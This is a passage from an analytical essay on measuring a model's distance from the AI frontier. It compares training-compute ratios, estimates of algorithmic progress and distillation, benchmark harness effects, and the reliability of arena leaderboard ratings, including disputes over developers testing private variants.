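That explains how GPT-5 could use less compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, more specialised training data and more time, and that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. This part of the argument is informed conjecture about decisions inside the company. The conclusion also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 as a whole,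 since the company's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The largest known run is not necessarily the latest flagship or the best model. Which run counts as the largest can also change when estimates are revised, without any new run. In the May 2026 table, GPT-4.5 held the record from February 2025 until Grok 4 came out in July. The mid-2025 list had Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above either estimate for GPT-4.5, so on those figures GPT-4.5 never held the record. Anyone reporting a compute ratio needs to name the reference run and the edition of the estimate.

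### A ratio with an uncertain denominator

Suppose a university releases a model in late August 2025 and reports training compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest known training run is Grok 4, and the best-scoring released model is GPT-5. The last column below shows the range of the ratio if the compute estimate for the reference run is off by up to a factor of three in either direction.

| Reference run | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Ratio | Range with a factor-of-three error |
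|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1/100 | 1/300 to 1/33 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1/13 | 1/40 to 1/4.4 |

The two ranges barely overlap. They are answers to different questions, so merging them into "between 1/300 and 1/4" would be a mistake. It is better to say that the model used about 1/100 of the estimated compute of Grok 4, the largest known run, or 1/300 to 1/33 if that estimate is right to within a factor of three.

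A factor of three is a small margin of error for estimates labeled "speculative". With the full factor of 31, the university's compute was between about 1/3,100 and 1/3 of Grok 4's. It was between about 1/410 and 2.3 times GPT-5's, so the university might even have used more compute than OpenAI. If the university's own figure were also uncertain by a factor of three, two independent factor-of-three errors would combine to a factor of 4.7, not 9, because both are unlikely to be at their worst at once.

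The upper end of the range for Grok 4, a ratio of 1/33, requires the estimates for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 to be too high as well. If only the Grok 4 estimate were wrong, and xAI used a third of the estimated compute, about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-4.5 would be the largest known run, at 3.8 × 10²⁶, and the university's ratio would be 1/76. The other two estimates could also be too high, especially the one for Grok 3, since Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on what it knew about Grok 3.

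Apart from errors in the known estimates, a model's ratio to the largest known run is an upper limit on its true ratio, because an undisclosed run can increase the denominator but not reduce it. If a company had secretly completed a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2025, the university's true ratio would be 1/400. A secret run smaller than Grok 4's would not affect the ratio.

Undisclosed training runs larger than Grok 4's are quite plausible by 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, probably had the least, equivalent to about 615,000 H100s, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.6 million for Google DeepMind. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute that year for research and development and the rest to serve users. Half of its year-end capacity could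 have supplied Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in about 12 days. A shortage of chips would therefore not have prevented OpenAI from doing a run of that size, although this doesn't show that it did one.

### What developers have to report

Regulators can demand some of the missing figures, but the public may not see them. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources used in training, for example as a FLOP count, and to share this with the EU's AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Act protects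 trade secrets and doesn't require the list to include the models' compute.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but the law does not require the report to include a FLOP total.

A compute threshold can still limit how far behind the frontier a model could be. Anthropic told Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used at least 1/20 of Claude's compute. But such limits become less informative as more models pass the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. It also considers thresholds set relative to the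 largest training run at the time. A regulator could apply such a threshold accurately only if it knew the size of that run, so developers would have to report how much compute they used, not just that they had passed a threshold.

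## How much does a gap in compute say about a gap in ability?

A compute ratio measures resources, and developers differ widely in how much ability they get from each FLOP. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 show how far resources and results can diverge. Kimi K2.5 was released about six and a half months after Grok 4.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Uncertainty interval |
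|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |

Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 0.8 points lower. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so it is safest to treat the scores as equal. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a tenth of it would be nearly nine times as much as Kimi K2.5 used.

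### Effective compute

The algorithms and data that a developer trains with make up its training recipe. Effective compute combines the quality of the recipe and the amount of raw compute in one number:

> effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain measures how much less compute a training recipe needs than an older reference recipe to reach the same ability. If the new recipe needs a fifth of the compute, its gain is 5. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe, the model has 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute and should match an earlier model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old recipe.

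*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in raw compute and a 25-fold gain from algorithms. For recent years, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms to get about 11-fold, which it rounds down to 10.

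Much of the efficiency gain usually called "algorithmic progress" may come from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. A tenfold gain every year would make the later recipe about a million times as efficient, and the two network designs don't look different enough to explain that. Cleaner text and synthetic data could plausibly explain much of the rest, though Epoch AI isn't convinced that they explain all of it.

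Using a single figure for efficiency gains also assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A developer with little compute may therefore gain less from an invention like the transformer than a developer with a lot. These results come from very small training runs, of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the size of the advantage at the scale of Kimi K2.5 is uncertain.

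### How fast the required compute falls

If recipes improve at a steady rate, a model's date gives some idea of how much compute it needed. Estimates of this rate differ, partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the oldest of the estimates compared here, fitted a statistical model to 230 language models. It found a gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years, or threefold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. It also assumes that all developers had equally good recipes at any given time. Epoch AI calls that assumption clearly false and reports an objection that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

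Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the combined benchmark scale behind the ECI, in its original units. They modelled a model's ability, C, as

> C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the ability gained from more compute with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The average estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The values of b calculated for other models rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To match one year of that improvement with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

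The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a rate of 20 times a year, while using Llama 2 alone gives 4. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the rate to 2.7, but that method is biased because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the fit attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute.

The third estimate is much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. For each of a series of score thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The median result across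 thresholds is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives a factor of about 60.

The last column below applies each rate to the 6.6 months between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it measures | Fall over 6.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.8 times |
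| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | Recipes of the most capable models, without distilled ones | 2.7 times |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Cheapest models to reach an existing score, 2023–2025 | 4.6 to 9.6 times |

MIRI's catch-up rate suits this pair best, since Moonshot was matching a score that others had already reached. Even at 60 times a year, the expected reduction in compute is less than tenfold, which leaves a factor of nine unexplained. If better recipes accounted for the whole gap, they would have to be improving about 3,000-fold a year.

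The most likely explanation is that Grok 4 was a poor baseline. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. GPT-5 had an estimated 11 times the compute of Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly higher, so using GPT-5 instead of Grok 4 removes most of the discrepancy. Errors in the compute estimates could explain some of the rest.

Outliers like this affect MIRI's method too, because the first model to reach a threshold sets the starting point of its line. The main analysis leaves out speculative compute estimates. When *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* included them, Grok 4's among them, the estimated compute needed to reach one threshold fell by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ per year. Dropping Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 changed the main result less, lowering the weighted average to 44× per year and leaving the median at 16×.

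The estimates of 6 and 60 differ partly because they measure different quantities. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tracked the models trained with the least compute at each level of ability and got a median of 10 times a year, with individual results from 2 to 400. Later developers can learn from earlier models and train on their outputs, so catching up can be faster than improving training methods at the frontier. MIRI's overall estimate for catch-up is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still finds existing estimates of efficiency progress an order of magnitude apart. These rates are too uncertain to convert a compute ratio into a precise difference in ability.

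### How developers with less compute catch up

Better training methods don't by themselves close the gap between two developers if both benefit equally. If both become six times as efficient, the one with ten times the compute still has ten times the effective compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho therefore asks what helps the developers Epoch AI calls "compute-poor" more than it helps their richer rivals. He considers three approaches: inventing better methods, copying those of others, and training on a stronger model's outputs.

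A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to economise, and DeepSeek has produced well-known innovations in network design and reinforcement learning. A company with smaller runs can also take more risks with experiments, since each failure wastes less compute. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and richer companies can run more tests. They can also pay researchers more. Ho puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho concludes that richer companies probably have the advantage in invention, if either side does.

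Others can copy a model quickly even when its developer reveals little. Within seven months of DeepMind presenting AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, but it scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

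Copying takes time, however. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model, which might take three months, and the frontier would keep moving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished methods. Richer companies can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their models and methods. Ho doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

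### What distillation contributes

Distillation is now commonly used loosely to mean training a model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. In the original, stricter sense, the smaller model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The strict form requires access to those probabilities, whereas anyone with a paid account can collect a closed model's answers, though the terms of service may forbid training on them.

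Distillation can appear to save a lot of compute because the new model's own figure leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute. This is a different kind of efficiency from a better algorithm. If the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distilling it can produce similar ability with less compute, but it offers no obvious way to produce a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

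For recent models, the clearest numbers in Ho's essay come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, he finds that distillation saved a factor of a hundred or more in pre-training compute. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond it saved only several-fold. The loss of ability in small models also varied by subject:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
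|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model almost matches its teacher on MATH but is 22 points behind on GPQA. Measuring only mathematics would therefore greatly overstate how much compute a developer can save when copying a model's general ability.

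There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks using a sixth as many training tokens. Other parts of the training recipe may also have helped, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. Another clue comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which Ho thinks, based on their speed, may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the gap is more noticeable on the ECI, where Epoch AI puts the smaller model 4.4 points lower.

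One of these examples measures a saving in tokens and the other a saving in parameters, and neither translates directly into compute. A better test would train the same model with and without a teacher's outputs, keep total compute equal, and compare the results on a wide range of tasks. None of Ho's examples does all of this. Comparing estimates of algorithmic progress is also inconclusive. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their data, their central estimate fell from 6 times a year to 5, but they note that it is often unclear from public information which models are distilled.

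It is equally unclear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K2.5. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. The 10 million or more exchanges alleged in MiniMax's case could amount to about 100 billion tokens, if each contained around 10,000. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. These volumes show that distillation was feasible, but not what share of any model's score came from it.

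Distillation also has limits that more data won't remove. A company can withhold its best model, and Ho notes that developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to build reasoning skills across many kinds of task. He tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. That seems a fair reading of patchy evidence, and he acknowledges that a breakthrough could prove him wrong.

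### When the compute ratio predicts ability

The ratio of two models' compute is most informative when the models have similar recipes, including similar data, and came out at about the same time. Within the Llama families, ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. With a slope k of 0.168, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units of ability. Ho and colleagues find that the frontier of ability rises by 0.55 units a year, so a model that uses the frontier's current recipe with a tenth of the compute should be about 8½ months behind. Using each family's own k gives 6 to 10 months.

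A tenfold gap in compute corresponds to about 17 months of growth when frontier compute grows fivefold a year. The lag in ability is shorter because frontier models improve through better recipes as well as more compute. Converting a compute gap into months of compute growth therefore overstates the lag in ability, even under ideal conditions.

The prediction can fail completely when two models have different recipes. Kimi K2.5 used an 86th of Grok 4's compute but matched its ability, which is 2.51 on the same scale. A model with Grok 4's recipe and Kimi K2.5's compute should score about 1.76, the level of GPT-4o, from 2024.

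Models trained with nearly equal compute can also differ considerably in ability. In July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which was trained with an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 145.8 on the ECI. Eleven days later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 140.8. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the true difference may be smaller than 5 points.

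*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% came from differences between individual models that neither release date nor developer explained. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

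That spread gives a rough idea of how reliably a compute ratio predicts which model scores higher. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then of two models from the same developer and period, the one with three times the compute would score higher in about 70% of cases. That rises to about 87% with ten times the compute and about 99% with a hundred times. The ratio is less reliable for models from different developers, because developers also differ in average efficiency.

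Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, because their best model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, far more than differences in efficiency could offset. Part of that increase depends on an estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, ten times Epoch AI's figure. With the lower figure and the same fitted slope, compute would still account for most of the rise in the top score. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute remained the main driver when they left out models with this kind of estimate.

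The compute ratio may well understate the gap in ability for a university's model. Mertens and colleagues found that every major developer got more from its compute than small developers did, on average. Their regression implies that Alibaba's Qwen models were about seven times as efficient as small developers' models. A project with a tenth of Alibaba's compute and a typical small developer's efficiency would have only about a seventieth of its effective compute. But many of the small developers in the data had only adapted someone else's model, so a well-run university project could do considerably better.

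## What do benchmark scores and arena rank at release show?

The compute ratio predicts ability only loosely, so finding out how good a model is requires testing it. The simplest measure is the score gap on one benchmark. When Epoch AI tested many models on the same benchmarks, OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best-performing downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the competition problems of MATH Level 5. The gap between the same two models therefore depends on the subject tested.

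Small gaps can be noise. In the same data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 56% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly and Llama 3.1 405B answered 51%. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for Claude's score and 3 for Llama's. If these describe independent errors in the two scores, the difference has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a gap of 5 could easily be luck, while a gap of 20 is much too large to be.

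### Conditions for a fair comparison

A score gap is informative only if both models answered the same questions under the same conditions. Even then, leaked questions or a test that is too easy or too hard for both models can distort it. Small details of procedure can also affect scores. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI prompted each model to think step by step and finish with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 14%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. It probably often failed to answer in the required form, in which case its score partly measures how well it followed instructions.

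It is unfair to compare a base model with a chat model. A base model, which has had only pre-training, doesn't reliably follow instructions, so evaluators usually show it a few solved examples and then check which answer it gives the highest probability. A chat model has had further training, so evaluators can give it the question alone and let it reason before it answers. The fair comparison for a base model is another base model, which can be hard to find at the frontier because closed developers rarely offer theirs.

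Who runs the test also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Comparing a university's own score for its new model with an independent score for the frontier will therefore tend to make the gap look too small.

The harness can matter more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day. The first comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning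 between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model, Astra, has best scores that differ by 37 points between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, and its scores at high effort differ by 45. In the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, and it did better with reasoning off than on low. In the Provider Adapter, the setting made little difference to the score.

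Mixing harnesses can greatly exaggerate a gap. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra led by 55 points, not 92. The gap also depends on which harness the models share. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores. If those settings also tripled the 7.8%, Astra's lead with them switched on would be about 77 points.

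ARC Prize now reports both results and treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies. That seems right for measuring a university's model, since a university is unlikely to have built its own system for managing long conversations. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with the software OpenAI supplies.

### What release tables leave out

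Developers choose which models to compare their own with. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, which Willison quotes, called it the best multimodal model "in its class" and compared it with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 tracked models on the ECI at its release. Both statements can be true because the class can exclude higher-ranked models.

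A table of open models of similar size can help someone decide which one to download, but it can't show how far they are from the frontier. A table of only the downloadable models in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results would have put Phi-4 first with a gap of zero, leaving out the 20 points between it and o1. Adding a row for the best score any model had reached by the release date, from the same evaluator and with the same settings, would show the gap. Without that comparison, the release table supports only claims about the models in it.

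### From votes to ratings

Arenas avoid some of these problems, because both models answer the same prompt at the same time. The arena rating comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for estimating the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each model a positive strength, π, and assumes that

> probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, and the arena displays them on a scale borrowed from chess, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold ratio of strengths. If two models are d points apart, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated one, counting a tie as half a win, is

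> 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model that leads by 50 points has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)), or 57%. A 100-point lead gives 64%, so the weaker model still wins more than a third of the time. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

Simple win rates would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry fit corrects for that and can also compare models that never met. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of their matches. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of LMArena's arena, points out that such inferences need an unbiased sample of matches, similar tasks throughout, and a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other.

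### Why rank moves when the rating does not

A model's rank can change while its rating stays fixed, because rank depends on which other models are listed. Suppose a university's model is rated 1,450 and the best model in the arena is rated 1,500. The two rows below show the university's model on two invented leaderboards.

| Models rated above it | Rank | Distance from the top | Expected votes against the top model |
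|---|---|---|---|
| Two: one from company A at 1,500 and one from company B at 1,480 | 3rd | 50 points | 43% |
| The same two, plus three more versions from A, two more from B, and five models from other companies, all between 1,455 and 1,498 | 13th | 50 points | 43% |

The university's model drops ten places although neither its rating nor the frontier has changed. Real leaderboards are crowded enough for this to happen. According to Stanford HAI, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other in March 2026, so the top model would be expected to win about 53% of votes against the fourth. If each company listed five versions within that range, a model rated one point below it would rank 21st.

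A model's rank also falls as newer models come out. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th of 101 on the ECI at release and later 160th of 248 on Epoch AI's page, mostly because of what other developers released afterwards. A rank at release therefore has to come from a copy of the table saved at the time.

Deleting the newer models from today's arena table would not reproduce the old one, because LMArena keeps refitting the ratings and many old models no longer take part. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The prompts also changed. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and retired models are not tested on the newer prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through, as the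 tasks changed, produced a different ranking.

A table saved on the release date may contain too few votes for a precise rating. When two models are nearly even, a one-point difference in rating corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of the vote. A model with 200 votes therefore has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±50 rating points, while one with 3,000 votes has a margin of about ±12. A sensible compromise is to use the first saved table in which the model has a few thousand votes, and to state the date and number of votes.

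### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly argues that some developers could test many unreleased variants in the arena and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They asked anonymous models who had made them, and counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models in the arena, and they disclose this.

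Picking the best of several results inflates a rating even if the variants are equally good, because each result includes some luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who keeps only the higher score benefits from that noise.

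The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* helps little, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena adds that the result depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in.

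A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equal variants would on average be rated about 14 points (2¼ standard errors) too high. But the variants developers test do differ, so developers can choose the one voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if the aim is to please the arena's voters, but this selection makes the rating weaker evidence of general ability, especially when competitors have submitted only one version.

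LMArena says that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the rating as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply from LMArena, which he thought avoided the main point. He argues that letting companies withdraw poor results encourages them to game the leaderboard and hides useful information about how well they build models.

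### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta's launch announcement gave an arena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download. The arena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. They released more than 2,000 of the customised model's battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the arena and changed their policy. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one developer that tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that ranked second, which matches the original paper's account of Meta.

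The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). That was a fall of thirty places, but The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal, so it is hard to tell from the ranks alone how much the customisation helped. Anyone measuring a model's distance from the frontier has to check that the name in the arena table matches the released model exactly.

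### Unequal sampling and access to data

Some models appear in the arena more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that the most-used models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on a given day, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, developed an algorithm for pairing models, which Singh and colleagues describe as favouring pairs whose relative strength was most uncertain. But they saw no evidence that the arena was using it. LMArena says it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

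More battles make a rating more precise without making it higher. They also give the developer more of the prompts that arena visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena disputes the treatment of open models and puts their share at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about labels, because Singh and colleagues count another 41 models, with 8.9% of the data, separately as fully open-source. Together, the two groups received 38.6%.

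To measure how much access to arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the later training data coming from the arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts judged by GPT-4o, their win rates against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, an academic knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the arena data didn't improve that kind of knowledge.

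A rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is equivalent to about 200 points on the rating scale. LMArena objects that a fixed set of questions judged by a language model is not the arena. The experiment indeed doesn't measure human votes, so the 200 points are a poor estimate of the effect on a real rating. But some of the gain probably carries over to the arena, because prompts recur there. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

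### What voters can and cannot judge

Voters' preferences between two answers seem fairly stable over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Because voters became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better, rating differences are safer to compare over time than satisfaction scores, which would make an unchanged model appear to get worse.

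A preference can still depend on things other than the quality of the content. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the arena, introduced "style control" to estimate how much of a rating came from presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a method that accounts for which models competed in each battle, which answer was longer, and which had more headings, bold text and lists. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the method attributes that advantage to length and lowers the ratings of models that write long answers.

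The length measure is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length, so 20 extra tokens count far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If the measure is in standard deviations, as is usual, one standard deviation of extra length corresponded to about 43 rating points, almost as much as the 50-point gap in the invented leaderboard.

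With style control on, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall but moved from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts. An archived rank is therefore incomplete without a note of whether style control was on.

LMSYS warns that the correction may go too far, because length and quality can have a common cause. A worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better, and the method can't fully separate the two effects. The original version also left out some influences. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends it to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

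Such adjustments cannot make voters notice mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Arena visitors may also be unable to check a long proof or a legal citation, and may not run the code that a model wrote. The choice of prompts also limits what arena rank measures. One sample of 33,000 arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Singh and colleagues report that arena users tended to be developers, and that the arena accepted at most 12,000 characters per prompt, which excludes work on long documents.

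### What a gap of 2.7% means

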